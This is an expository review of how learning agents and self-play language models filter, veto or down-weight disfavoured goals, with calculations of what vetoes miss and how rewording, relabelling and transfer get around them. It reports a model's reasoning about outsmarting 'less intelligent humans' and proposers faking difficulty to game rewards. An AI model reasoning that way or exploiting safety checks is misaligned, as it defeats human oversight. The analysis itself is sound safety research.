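An agent can learn from experience whether it can reach a goal, and *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) uses that experience to train a veto. The agents plan by generating targets, which are imagined future states to aim for on the way to a larger goal. In one test, the agent had to find a sword and a shield in a grid world before fighting a monster. About 3% of the generated targets were impossible states, such as a grid with no agent in it. About 5% were possible states that the agent could not reach from where it was. For example, the agent cannot drop the sword, so once it has picked it up, it cannot return to a state without it.

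The veto uses a small neural network, the evaluator, which takes the current state and a target and estimates how many steps the agent needs to get there. It outputs a probability for each number of steps up to a limit. Training moves the estimated distance from the state before a step towards one plus the estimated distance from the state after it. Arrival counts as zero further steps, and an episode that ends elsewhere counts as infinitely many. Training on an impossible target therefore pushes its estimated distance towards infinity. The probability of arriving within τ steps is the sum of the probabilities for 1 to τ steps, and the program can reject a target when this sum is close to zero.

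The choice of training examples matters too. Hindsight relabelling normally uses only states that the agent has visited, so an evaluator trained this way never encounters an impossible target. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues therefore drew half of the training targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes and a quarter from the generator's own proposals. With the evaluator attached, two planning agents chose impossible targets much less often and did better on new layouts. A veto on disfavoured goals should probably also be trained on the kinds of goals that its generator proposes.

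*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later account of this work, describes the evaluator as a firewall. If the evaluator wrongly rejects a reachable state and the agent later passes through it by chance, relabelling turns the visit into evidence against the rejection. A veto based on people's preferences lacks this advantage, because nothing that happens in a simulated kitchen can show that a goal was interesting after all or that the owner would not have minded.

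The reason for a veto also affects what the agent should do next. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues suggest that the agent can generate another target or explore at random. Random exploration is a reasonable response to an impossible target, but a poor one if the target was vetoed as dangerous. They also point out that when the evaluator wrongly rejects a reachable target, the agent may choose a riskier one.

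### Task filters in self-play language models

Language models can also train on tasks they write themselves. In the form of self-play discussed here, a proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model played both roles on small Python problems, such as predicting a program's output. This training used no human-written tasks and raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4.

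A proposal becomes a training task only if its program passes three checks. The program must run without error and return something, use no package on a list of those that could damage the system, and give the same output when run twice. If too few proposals pass, the training program fills the batch with tasks that passed earlier.

The results of these checks also affect the proposer's reward. A valid task earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. A proposal that fails the filter counts as badly formatted and earns −1. The filter keeps the task out of the curriculum, and the penalty makes similar proposals less likely. The prompt also lists the forbidden packages, so the proposer does not have to discover them by trial and error.

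Zhao, Wu and colleagues list the trial run before the package check. A system that followed this order would run harmful code once before rejecting it, so a safety check should come before anything executes.

The filter applies to tasks, not the model's reasoning. When the team trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, they found several worrying passages in its reasoning. In one, the stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this the "uh-oh moment" and concluded that the method still needs oversight. A few passages from one small model are not enough to establish that self-play caused this reasoning or that it affected the model's behaviour. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), a review, warns that unsafe reasoning can enter a self-play loop and grow with each round. If so, a veto on tasks would not be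 enough, because the model can reason unsafely while solving an acceptable task.

Other recent systems filter mainly for quality. In *Skill Self-Play* (2026), the basic reward for the proposer is 1 − 2|v − 0.5|, where v is the solver's success rate, so the reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. A proposer trained on this reward alone often learns to fake difficulty with ill-posed or unsolvable tasks. The system therefore gives the proposer this reward only for tasks that pass a yes-or-no validity filter.

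*Explorer-Zero* (2026) rejects proposals that break fixed rules. A proposal must include a final task description and a checklist without redundant steps, and any application or object in the description must also appear in the proposer's own exploration. The share of proposals that passed rose from roughly 45% to around 80% over training, so each accepted task took about 1.3 proposals instead of 2.2. The proposer got better at satisfying the rules, but its tasks did not necessarily get better.

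*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes filters that remove near-duplicates and filters based on how consistent a model's answers are. One method it covers, CoT-Self-Instruct, uses a preference model to filter tasks whose answers a program cannot verify. Such a filter could in principle reject tasks that people object to, but of the filters described here, only the package list in Absolute Zero is meant to prevent harm.

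According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), R-Zero and Agent0 put a repetition penalty in the proposer's reward. This is closer to soft reweighting than to a veto, since a repeated question can still enter training.

### How much a fallible veto lets through

A veto blocks every goal it covers, but it may not cover every disfavoured goal. In an invented pool of 15 favoured and 90 disfavoured goals with equal progress weights, a veto that misses 1% of the disfavoured goals misses 0.9 of them on average. The missed goals then have the same total weight, on average, as all 90 would have with a multiplier of 0.01. The two methods distribute practice differently, as the table shows for this pool when the veto misses exactly one goal.

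| Over 10,000 episodes | Multiplier of 0.01 | Veto that misses one goal |
|---|---|---|
| Disfavoured share | 5.7% | 6.3% |
| Attempts at disfavoured goals | 566 | 625 |
| Disfavoured goals attempted | nearly all 90 | 1 |
| Attempts at each of these goals | about 6 | 625 |

Whether the multiplier or the veto is worse depends on the harm. If each of the 90 goals can break something at the first attempt, the multiplier is worse, because the robot tries nearly all of them instead of one. If people object to the robot learning the skill, the veto may be worse, because 625 attempts may be enough to master the goal, while the six under the multiplier may teach the robot very little.

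A veto's results also depend more on luck. If each goal has an independent 1% chance of being missed, there is a 40% chance that the veto catches all 90, a 37% chance that it misses one and a 23% chance that it misses two or more. With two misses, the disfavoured share is 12%. In practice, the misses would probably cluster, because a model that fails to flag one drawer of private letters is likely to fail to flag the next.

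A veto has to be very accurate to match OMNI's multiplier of 0.001. In this pool, that multiplier gives disfavoured goals a combined share of 0.6%, about a tenth of what a single goal missed by the veto receives. Wrong vetoes increase the missed goal's share because fewer favoured goals remain. If the program also excludes three of the 15 favoured goals by mistake, that share rises from 6.3% to 7.7%.

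The worst case occurs when the agent has stopped improving at its favoured goals. Suppose the sampler uses raw progress, and progress on each favoured goal is a thousandth of that on the missed goal. The missed goal then gets 1 / (1 + 15 × 0.001), or 98.5% of all practice. A cap on the disfavoured group's share would not prevent this, because the program has classed the missed goal as favoured and so does not count it towards the cap.

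### Wrong vetoes that nobody notices

When a program wrongly vetoes a goal, the agent never practises it, so there is no record of what practice would have achieved. Soft reweighting leaves a few attempts to examine. A wrong veto does the most harm when learning the goal would have helped the agent learn later ones.

People can correct mistaken vetoes by periodically reviewing a random sample of vetoed goals and restoring those that the program should have allowed. If 5% of vetoes are wrong, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. If 1% are wrong, the sample needs 299 goals for the same chance. Review also requires a log of rejected goals and the reasons for rejecting them. The archive in OMNI-EPIC, as Faldor and colleagues describe it, holds only learned and failed tasks.

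To find disfavoured goals that the veto missed, people should sample practice episodes instead of goals. A missed goal that takes up 6.3% of practice has a 96% chance of appearing in 50 random episodes. The more the agent practises a missed goal, the sooner this method finds it, but it is too slow for a goal that does its damage at the first attempt.

### Goals reworded or split into steps

A veto on "open the drawer with the medical letters" may not stop "open the second drawer of the bureau". A generator can also split the goal into walking to the bureau, pulling a handle and looking down, each of which sounds harmless. Similarly, a code filter that only looks for forbidden packages would pass a program that erases a file's contents with Python's built-in "open" function, which needs no package.

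A more robust veto would check the outcome instead of the goal's wording. The designer describes states to avoid, such as a running microwave with metal inside, and the program compares these with the state that an attempt produces. Rewording the goal or splitting it into steps does not get around this veto, because the final step still produces the forbidden state, even if that step is only "press start".

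In simulation, the program can run the attempt and drop the episode from the training data if it ends in a forbidden state. On a real robot, the program has to predict the outcome before the attempt. An evaluator like that of Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues might make this prediction if it estimated the chance of reaching a forbidden state, although they did not test theirs for this purpose.

Outcome checks also make mistakes. In OMNI-EPIC, the code that tested whether the robot had succeeded agreed with human raters 72.7% of the time in a study with 50 participants. Newer models may write better tests, but a safety veto with that level of disagreement could miss far more than 1% of disfavoured outcomes. Even an accurate veto on attempts does not stop the agent from learning a skill by practising other goals.

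### Generators that repeat rejected proposals

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that their generator could cycle between types of task that the second check keeps rejecting. They consider this unlikely because task generation is random. However, they set the generator's temperature, which controls the randomness of a language model's output, to zero. Most of the variety must therefore come from the archive task picked at the start of each round. If discarded tasks aren't recorded in the archive, picking the same task again before the archive changes would give the generator the same prompt, and it would probably propose much the same task.

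Telling the generator about rejected tasks should help. When Faldor and colleagues stopped showing it the tasks that the robot had failed, it proposed similar tasks again, and the robot learned 7 tasks instead of 16. Each version was run only once, though, and the tasks had been failed, not rejected. *Learning What to Practice* describes DiagEvo, a system that stores the recurring causes of the solver's errors and uses them to guide new questions. A designer could store reasons for rejection in the same way. A generator given the reason "private papers" can avoid the filing cabinet as well as the bureau, whereas one told only "rejected" may just reword the goal.

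Rewarding the generator for accepted proposals is riskier, because training then favours whatever passes the check, including disfavoured goals that the check misses. A veto that misses 1% of disfavoured goals in a test could miss far more once the generator has learned which ones get through. The designer may not need such a reward. In Absolute Zero, training only the solver, while still prompting the model for new tasks, lowered the average benchmark score by just 1.4 points. If the generator needs training, the designer could add a second check that does not affect the generator's reward, so that training does not teach it to exploit that check's mistakes.

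## How often disfavoured goals are still pursued

A small multiplier makes each choice of a disfavoured goal unlikely, but a training run contains a great many choices. If a run has N episodes and the sampler picks a goal with probability p in each one, then

expected attempts = N × p

chance of at least one attempt = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

### Attempts over a whole run

Zhang and colleagues trained each Crafter agent for 100 million steps, with at most 1,500 steps per episode, so each run had at least 66,667 episodes. Suppose 15 favoured goals and one disfavoured goal have equal progress weights. With OMNI's multiplier of 0.001, p is 0.001/15.001, or about 1 in 15,000. Over 66,667 episodes, the agent would attempt the disfavoured goal about 4.4 times on average, with about a 99% chance of at least one attempt. The table shows the same calculation for other multipliers.

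| Multiplier | Expected attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 4,167 | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 44 | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 4.4 | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 0.44 | 36% |
| 0.00001 | 0.044 | 4.3% |
| 0.000002 | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| 0 (hard veto) | 0 | 0% |

To keep the chance of an attempt under 1%, the designer needs a multiplier of about 0.000002, several hundred times smaller than OMNI's. With 90 disfavoured goals, the agent makes about 400 attempts at them under OMNI's multiplier, and keeping the chance of attempting any of them under 1% requires a multiplier of about 0.000000025. Shorter episodes also lead to more attempts. If the average episode lasts 500 steps, the agent attempts the single disfavoured goal 13 times instead of 4.4.

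This calculation assumes that p is constant and the choices are independent. If p varies, the expected number of attempts is the sum of p over all episodes, and the chance of at least one is roughly 1 − e^(−sum). A short period when p is high can then account for most of the attempts. Suppose the sampler uses raw progress, and for 1% of the run the favoured goals progress a thousandth as fast as the disfavoured one. In those 667 episodes p is 1 in 16, so the agent makes about 42 attempts, nearly ten times as many as in the other 99%. Under the 0.000002 multiplier, the same period raises the chance of at least one attempt from 0.9% to about 9%.

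Disfavoured goals can also be pursued more often at the start of training. OMNI's published algorithm chooses uniformly among all tasks until its first evaluation. In the pool of 16 goals, 100 uniform episodes would include about six attempts at the disfavoured goal, more than in the entire rest of the run with the multiplier applied. A veto would also have no effect during this period if the program applies it only when it recalculates the probabilities.

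### Harms that add up and harms that happen once

Some harms grow with the number of attempts. If a robot wears down a drawer's runners slightly each time it opens the drawer, cutting 4,167 attempts to 4.4 prevents 99.9% of the wear. But if a single attempt can start a fire, the same reduction only lowers the chance of at least one attempt from near certainty to 99%.

If each attempt at a disfavoured goal causes harm with probability q, the chance of harm over the run is 1 − (1 − pq)^N. With the 0.001 multiplier, this is 4.3% when q is 1% and 89% when q is 50%. The value of q depends on the agent's skill. An untrained robot that tries to put a metal pan in the microwave will probably fail to pick up the pan. Its attempts become more dangerous as it learns to handle pans and doors while practising other goals. By contrast, carrying a kettle of boiling water is most dangerous in the earliest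 attempts, because the harm comes from failing.

For physical damage, N should count only real episodes. A robot would need 46 days without a break to complete 66,667 one-minute episodes, so most of its practice will probably be in simulation. If it then practises for 1,000 episodes in a real kitchen, the 0.001 multiplier gives a 6.4% chance of at least one real attempt. A multiplier of 0.00015 would reduce this to 1%. If people object to the skill itself, the simulated attempts still count.

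### Attempts, outcomes and abilities

The formulas count only the episodes in which the sampler picks the disfavoured goal. People may care more about how often the disfavoured outcome happens, whatever the agent was trying to do, or about whether the agent could achieve it on command. A veto in the sampler stops the agent from choosing the goal for practice, but does not guarantee that the outcome never happens or that the agent cannot achieve it. Test episodes, hindsight relabelling, subgoals and transfer all bypass the sampler, so they weaken both soft reweighting and hard vetoes.

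### Test episodes

OMNI's program periodically tests the policy on every task, including those it has labelled boring. Before training starts, it also measures how often random actions complete each task. The multiplier affects neither step. If a program tests each goal ten times in each of 100 rounds, the agent attempts a disfavoured goal 1,000 times in tests, compared with 4.4 times while practising.

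Tests can outnumber practice episodes. To get accurate reference figures for one experiment, Gaven and colleagues ran 2,048 tests on each of five groups of goals after every 1,000 practice episodes, or about ten tests per episode.

OMNI does not train on its test episodes, so they add attempts but do not improve the agent's skill. These attempts do no damage in a simulator, but on a real robot they could be the main source of danger.

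A designer can close this route by removing disfavoured goals from the tests. Under soft reweighting, the sampler still needs a success rate to calculate a goal's weight, and four or five practice attempts in a whole run are too few to estimate one. Under a veto, the sampler does not need the success rate, but people can no longer see whether the agent can achieve the goal, and the remaining record can mislead them. In an experiment by Gaven and colleagues, a sampler that tracked each goal separately assumed a success rate of zero for unseen goals. Its average error on unseen grasping goals was 0.98, because the agent could already achieve nearly all of them.

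Testing disfavoured goals only in simulation would still provide the information without the physical danger, if the simulator is enough like the real kitchen. A learned predictor like MAGELLAN needs no tests, but in Little-Zoo it was least accurate on unseen carnivore goals, the hardest category.

### Relabelled accidents

*GCHR* (2025) points out that hindsight relabelling turns a failed attempt into a success by construction. If a robot accidentally leaves a metal pan in the microwave in one of every 1,000 episodes, a run of 66,667 episodes gives the program about 67 successful examples of a goal that the sampler may never have chosen.

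Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, measured how much relabelling matters. Their agent explored the kitchen of ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation in which it can fill a sink, freeze water and boil it. Each goal was a phrase, such as "a substance called water", and the agent achieved it when the phrase appeared in the description of the room. After each episode, a program called the social peer listed which of 14 relevant goals the agent had achieved. The researchers trained each version of the agent for 800,000 steps, in episodes of up to 30 steps, with ten runs per version. They called a goal hard if the agent first needed water to achieve it.

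| Version | Goals the agent attempts | Outcomes the program relabels | Score, all goals | Score, hard goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | those already achieved | the 14 relevant goals | 72 | 51 |
| No relabelling | the 14 relevant goals | none | 4 | 0 |
| Exhaustive relabelling | those already achieved | every outcome described | 0 | 0 |
| Nonsense goals added | the 14, plus 100 impossible ones | the 14 relevant goals | 68 | 42 |

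The agent learned almost nothing without relabelling. The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the version without relabelling also lacked the base agent's special memory for past episodes. An agent that relabelled everything did no better. It collected about 50,000 goals, such as containers inside other containers, and the relevant ones were lost among them. The experimenters stopped its run halfway through.

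The version with nonsense goals comes closest to a test of reweighting. Adding 100 impossible goals to the list cut each relevant goal's share of attempts to about an eighth (from 1 in 14 to 1 in 114). The score fell only from 72 to 68, which Teodorescu and colleagues report as no significant difference. However, scores varied so much between runs that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. If the program keeps relabelling a disfavoured goal, cutting its attempts to an eighth may do little to stop the agent learning it. The result does not show what would happen with OMNI's multiplier of 0.001, because that multiplier cuts attempts much further and the nonsense goals may have helped by prompting varied behaviour.

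How an agent chose its goals still affected its scores in ScienceWorld. An agent that followed some goals with another goal and took five random actions after an attempt scored 78 overall and 55 on hard goals. When it also favoured goals at which it was moderately competent, it scored 87 overall and 76 on hard goals.

The base agent's memory creates a further problem for soft reweighting. To train on past episodes, the program picks a goal uniformly at random and then an episode, with an even chance of picking one in which the agent achieved that goal. A goal achieved only once therefore gets as much training as one achieved all the time, about 7% of the total if there are 14 goals. When the experimenters instead weighted each goal by the amount of data recorded for it, the score fell to 50 overall and 17 on hard goals. So picking goals uniformly helps the agent learn rare favoured goals,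 but it would also help the agent learn a disfavoured goal that soft reweighting had made rare.

Relabelling can also lead to new attempts. The ScienceWorld agent adds each relabelled goal to the list it later chooses from, so it can choose a goal that it first reached by accident. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025), the system relabels failed attempts as successes at other tasks, then runs the agent on those tasks. It uses the results to build a knowledge base of what to do and avoid. Relabelling raised the share of successful examples from half to about two-thirds, and task success rose on all benchmarks tested.

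To keep disfavoured goals from entering training through relabelling, the designer has to apply the veto or multiplier to both the list of achieved goals and the choice of past episodes for training. The failure of exhaustive relabelling suggests that leaving out irrelevant outcomes can help the agent, but leaving out an outcome that harder goals depend on could hurt it. If people disfavoured "a substance called water", the agent would get no successful examples of the state it needs for every hard goal. It probably could not reach those goals by chance, because an agent that took random actions for 800,000 steps never reached one.

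### Training on every goal at once

Hindsight relabelling usually picks one or a few goals for each record, so the program may overlook a goal it reached briefly by accident. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) describes LEO, a method that trains on every goal. An ordinary network estimates the value of each action from a state and a goal. LEO's network takes only the state and estimates these values for every goal, so each step of experience trains all the goals. With 512 goals in Craftax, LEO ran only 34% slower than training on one goal at a time.

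LEO's estimates can be rough because one network has to cover every goal at once. Matthews and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary network alongside it and let the agent act on a mixture of both networks' estimates. For example, the ordinary network never learned the goal of holding one piece of coal on its own. In the combined agent, LEO's network learned this goal early but imperfectly, so the agent sometimes got coal when given that goal. The ordinary network then learned a strong policy from these successes.

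If the sampler had vetoed coal, the agent might have stopped at the rough stage, since it would never have practised getting coal on command. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the sampler could choose coal as soon as the agent first came across it.

The designer could close this route by excluding the disfavoured goal's output from the training update, although some skill could still spread through the layers that all goals share. People would also lose the value estimate for that goal, which they could have used to notice that the agent was getting close to achieving it.

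A more drastic option is to train only on the goal the agent was attempting. One agent trained this way did fairly well in a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, but such agents did poorly in the full game with 512 goals.

### Subgoals and side effects

An agent may have to produce a disfavoured outcome to reach a favoured one. In Little-Zoo, for example, the agent has to grow a plant and a herbivore before it can grow a carnivore. If the designer vetoed "grow plant" and the agent succeeded at carnivore goals 900 times, it would still have grown at least 900 plants.

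This is no problem if people object to a goal only because practising it for its own sake is dull. If the outcome itself is dangerous, the designer has to forbid it in every episode, whatever the agent's goal. In Little-Zoo, a ban on grown plants would make all herbivore and carnivore goals impossible unless the designer provided another food. A ban on a narrower outcome, such as a running microwave with metal inside, would rule out fewer goals.

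An agent can learn intermediate skills even when its sampler in effect vetoes every goal but one. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated robot arm one picture of the state it should reach, with a block in the left-hand bin, and no rewards or demonstrations. Before it had ever put the block in the right place, the agent learned to move its hand, then to push the block, and then to pick it up and place it. A later study, *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), confirms that the same method collects all its data by attempting the one difficult goal.

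Some agents plan subgoals and train on them. In *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026), the critic trains on every goal in the current plan as well as the episode's final goal. When it was trained instead on randomly chosen outcomes from later in the episode, the agent learned only one of the test mazes. A veto therefore has to check each planned subgoal, and the planner needs a way around any that the veto rejects. If the only route through a maze passes through a forbidden spot, the agent can't reach anything beyond it.

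Disfavoured outcomes can also occur while the agent is exploring. In 800,000 steps, the random ScienceWorld agent produced 4,118 recorded occurrences of an empty sink with the tap running and 473 of water. Less random exploration would reduce such accidents, but the best agents in ScienceWorld deliberately explored at random after attempting a goal. The designer could instead block particular actions, such as turning on the tap, but the agent could then no longer achieve any favoured goal that needs them.

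### Transfer from similar goals

*Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that picking up an apple and picking up a carrot take very similar actions when both are in the kitchen. An agent that practises with apples will therefore probably learn to pick up carrots, even if nobody lets it try. Such transfer could explain most of the boring tasks that OMNI's agent learned.

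The sampler whose estimate of success on unseen goals was fixed at zero provides a rough measure of transfer, because its error on a category of these goals equals the agent's actual success rate there, averaged over training. The rate was 0.98 for unseen grasping goals, 0.78 for growing plants, 0.34 for herbivores and zero for carnivores, which this agent never mastered even with practice. This is an easy kind of transfer, since many of the unseen goals probably repeated a practised instruction in a new scene. It is also the relevant kind when a robot practises on one drawer and people are worried about another.

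Relabelling failed attempts can help an agent learn tasks other than the ones it trains on. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot policy attempts a task it cannot yet do, and the program trains it on other tasks that the failed attempts happened to accomplish. This training is meant to improve the policy at the original task too. It could also improve an agent at a vetoed task if the relabelled tasks are similar to it.

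This route is the hardest to close. The designer could veto the neighbouring goals too, but the agent would lose skills that people want. To keep the robot from learning to open the drawer of medical letters, the designer might have to keep it away from every drawer in the house. The designer could also train the policy to do nothing when it receives the disfavoured instruction. This would require practice episodes with that instruction, preferably in simulation, and the policy might still obey a reworded version.

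A separate network for each goal would limit transfer, but the agent would then have to learn each drawer task from scratch. People can test how much ability remains by giving the trained agent the disfavoured instruction in several wordings inside a simulator. They should also count how often the outcome occurs during ordinary tasks, since an agent that fails when instructed to produce it may still do so while pursuing another goal.

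## How much exploration each rule keeps

An agent learns nothing from the attempts a rule prevents. This does no harm if the goal is pointless. Otherwise, the agent may miss a useful skill, or other goals that it can reach only through this one. People also miss the evidence that they were wrong to disfavour the goal.

### The jam behind the lid

Suppose an interestingness model labels "twist the lid off a jar" dull because a kitchen robot can already turn a tap. People want the robot to learn "scoop out some jam", which it can do only once the jar is open. An untrained robot gets the lid off by chance in 1% of episodes and scoops out jam in 1% of those, or once in 10,000 episodes overall. If the robot first learns to open the jar 90% of the time, it scoops out jam in 0.9 × 0.01 of episodes, or about once in 111.

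Longer chains make the difference larger. If the jar stands behind a cupboard door that the robot also opens by chance 1% of the time, an untrained robot reaches the jam once in a million episodes. A robot that has mastered both the door and the lid reaches it about once in 123 episodes.

Often nobody knows in advance which goals are stepping stones to others. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) cites an older system called POET as evidence. POET trains a population of simulated agents, each paired with an obstacle course that changes during training, and periodically moves agents from one course to another. Some agents eventually solve courses that direct training cannot solve, using skills they learned on courses that nobody had set as preparation. POET's results show that such stepping stones exist, but not how often a goal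 that people call dull or dangerous turns out to be one.

### What it costs to keep a stepping stone

Suppose the robot needs 500 attempts to master the lid. As in the earlier calculation of attempts over a whole run, there are 66,667 episodes, with 15 favoured goals, including the jam, and one disfavoured goal, the lid, all with equal progress weights. OMNI's multiplier of 0.001 then gives the robot about four attempts at the lid, far too few to master it. A multiplier of about 0.11 gives it the 500 it needs, but the robot then pursues a disfavoured goal 500 times.

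The table shows this for several multipliers. It assumes that the robot learns to open the lid all at once on the 500th attempt and from then on uses the skill whenever it tries for the jam. Before that, its attempts at the jam succeed no more often than chance.

| Multiplier on the lid | Attempts at the lid | Episode at which the robot masters it | Times the robot reaches the jam |
|---|---|---|---|
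| 1 (no penalty) | 4,167 | 8,000 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 2,151 | 15,500 | 30 |
| 0.23 | 1,007 | 33,100 | 20 |
| 0.113 | about 500 | end of the run | 0.4 |
| 0.001 | 4.4 | never | 0.4 |
| 0 (hard veto) | 0 | never | 0.4 |

OMNI's multiplier keeps no more exploration here than a veto does. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.1 adds hundreds of attempts at the lid but doesn't get the robot to the jam. Real learning is more gradual, so the threshold is less sharp. If the robot's success rate with the lid rises steadily from 1% to 90% over the 500 attempts, it reaches the jam about 20 times with the 0.113 multiplier and still less than once with the 0.001 multiplier.

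The timing of the attempts matters as well as their number. If the robot practises opening the lid at full weight, it masters the skill after 8,000 episodes. If the program then vetoes the lid as a goal, the robot reaches the jam about 35 times in the rest of the run. The 0.113 multiplier leads to the same 500 attempts, but spaces them so far apart that the robot learns the skill too late for it to be useful. After the veto, the robot does not forget how to open the lid as long as it keeps opening the jar to reach the jam.

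If an agent learns only from its own attempts and a skill takes 500 attempts to master, any rule that lets the agent master the skill must allow at least 500 attempts. This is worthwhile for a dull goal, because 500 attempts take up only 0.75% of the run. But for a goal that causes harm in 1% of attempts, 500 attempts carry a 99.3% chance of at least one harmful episode.

Evidence that the label was wrong takes even longer to collect. After mastering the lid, the robot needs another 332 attempts (832 in total) for a 95% chance of reaching the jam at least once. Someone who reviews the four attempts under OMNI's multiplier will mostly see the robot fail to open the jar, and may take that as confirmation that the goal was pointless.

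### Learning the lid without practising it

Exploration and pursuit are less closely linked if the agent can get the skill another way or do without it. The figures here are calculated from the same example, not measured.

Transfer is the easiest way. Suppose that practice with taps and bottle caps teaches the robot to open jars 30% of the time before it has practised on one. It then reaches the jam about 13 times in 4,444 attempts, even under a veto. But transfer doesn't help when people object to the skill itself.

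An agent that practises in simulation can try things without causing physical damage. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) expected most agents that keep inventing new behaviour to train this way, because training in the real world is too expensive. They thought many of the near-term risks would come from the move to reality, where the physics differs from what the agent has learned. Researchers can study this without a robot by training an agent in a crude simulator and testing it in a more accurate one. Hughes and colleagues (2024) described the gap between simulation and reality as rapidly closing, citing simulators that neural networks learn from video. Even so, a robot that has practised with a weightless lid for 500 simulated episodes may still drop the real jar.

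A demonstration gives the robot a successful example without the robot having to make an attempt. If a person shows it how to open the jar and this cuts the practice it needs from 500 attempts to 50, a multiplier of 0.011 is enough. The robot then needs a tenth as many pursuits as it would without the demonstration, but still eleven times as many as OMNI's multiplier allows.

Robots can also share data. If one robot in a laboratory makes the 500 attempts and a thousand others train on its records, the average is about half an attempt per robot, and people can supervise all 500. The other robots may still need some practice, since their hands and jars will differ. Sharing also spreads unwanted skills faster than if each robot had to learn them itself.

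Finally, a person can take the lid off before every attempt at the jam. The robot then reaches the jam in 1% of attempts, or about 44 times in the run, without touching a lid. This is a better result than with no penalty at all. The robot will depend on a person to open jars, but the owner of a dangerous appliance may want that. In a simulator, this method only requires changing the starting state.

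### Exclusion in evolutionary search

Researchers in evolutionary search have studied a similar problem for decades. Their programs keep a population of candidate designs and repeatedly breed new ones from them. A design that breaks a rule, such as a machine part that costs too much, is called infeasible. The simplest treatment, known as the death penalty, gives every infeasible design a score of zero, so it has almost no chance of becoming a parent. But an infeasible design may contain features that a good one needs.

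Kimbrough, Koehler and colleagues (2008), in *On a Feasible-Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) genetic algorithm for constrained optimization*, studied an alternative that keeps feasible and infeasible designs in separate populations. The program breeds feasible designs for quality and infeasible ones to break the rules less badly. Offspring move to the other population when they start or stop obeying the rules. Kimbrough, Lu and Wood's *Exploring the Evolutionary Details of a Feasible-Infeasible Two-Population GA* describes test problems in which useful genetic material arose in either population and typically spread to both, so some infeasible designs helped produce feasible ones.

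Novelty search is closer to self-directed learning because it rewards designs for being different instead of good. Lehman and Stanley added the death penalty to it in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010) and called the result minimal criteria novelty search. In *Constrained Novelty Search*, Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius later compared it with three other methods for designing strategy game maps. A map was playable if paths connected each player's base to every other base and every resource. About 30,000 of a million random small maps were playable, compared with 10 of a million random large maps.

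The experimenters ran each method 50 times, breeding a population of 100 maps for 100 generations in each run. A map's novelty was the average fraction of tiles that differed between it and the 20 maps most like it, including some from earlier generations. Two of the methods kept unplayable maps in a separate population. One bred them towards playability, measured by counting missing paths, and the other bred them for novelty. The fourth method ignored playability. The table shows the results when the program made new maps mainly by combining pieces of two parents.

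| Treatment of unplayable maps | Large maps: runs that found a playable one (of 50) | Small maps: unplayable share at the end | Small maps: diversity of the playable ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of zero | 7 | 3% | 0.40 |
| Own population, bred towards playability | 50 | 48% | 0.47 |
| Own population, bred for novelty | 30 | 51% | 0.52 |
| No distinction | 34 | 85% | 0.52 |

Exclusion did badly on large maps because the first generation almost never contained a playable one. Every map then scored zero, and the program chose parents at random until it produced a playable map by chance. On small maps, exclusion always found playable maps, but they were less varied than those from the other methods.

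The two right-hand columns show the same trade-off as the jar example. The methods that produced more diverse playable maps also produced far more unplayable ones. But breeding unplayable maps for novelty gave as much diversity as making no distinction between playable and unplayable maps, with a much smaller share of unplayable maps. The experimenters partly determined that share, because their program bred half of the offspring from playable maps whenever those were in the minority.

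The disadvantage of exclusion almost disappeared when the program made each new map by altering a single parent. All four methods then found playable large maps in all 50 runs. Diversity on large maps was 0.540 with exclusion and 0.544 with the method that bred unplayable maps towards playability. The size of the disadvantage therefore depends on how the search makes new maps from existing ones.

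Excluding candidates can even help a search. In Lehman and Stanley's mazes, which had no outer walls, unconstrained novelty search explored the endless space outside and led the agent away from the exit. Minimal criteria novelty search did better because it ruled that space out. In Brant and Stanley's *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017), mazes evolve together with the agents that solve them. The core of the method is a minimum standard that candidates must meet to reproduce, yet a single run produced a broad range of both mazes and agents. A search can therefore exclude candidates and still keep finding new things.

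None of these experiments tested a graded penalty, which would be the closest match to soft reweighting. In older work on finding the single best design, a penalty that is too high acts like the death penalty, and one that is too low wastes effort on infeasible designs. Liapis and colleagues explain that penalties are harder to define in novelty search because it is unclear whether the program should lower the score of an unplayable map or lower the credit that a playable map gets for differing from an unplayable one.

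### From populations to one agent's curriculum

The result on large maps, 7 successful runs against 50, is probably the least relevant to an autotelic agent. Exclusion failed there because the search had no playable map to start from, whereas an agent's curriculum nearly always contains some permitted goals that the agent can already make progress on. *Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search* (Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, 2013) provides a fairer comparison, in which the search has playable maps from the start and each method gets 20 runs. Without those starting maps, and with two parents per map, exclusion found a playable large map in 3 of 20 runs. With them, every run of every method had playable maps, but the maps under exclusion were still less diverse, at 0.34 compared with 0.43 for the best of the other methods. With one parent per map, exclusion matched the best of the others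 at 0.50. If the comparison carries over at all, a veto on disfavoured goals might reduce the variety in what an agent learns by between zero and about a fifth.

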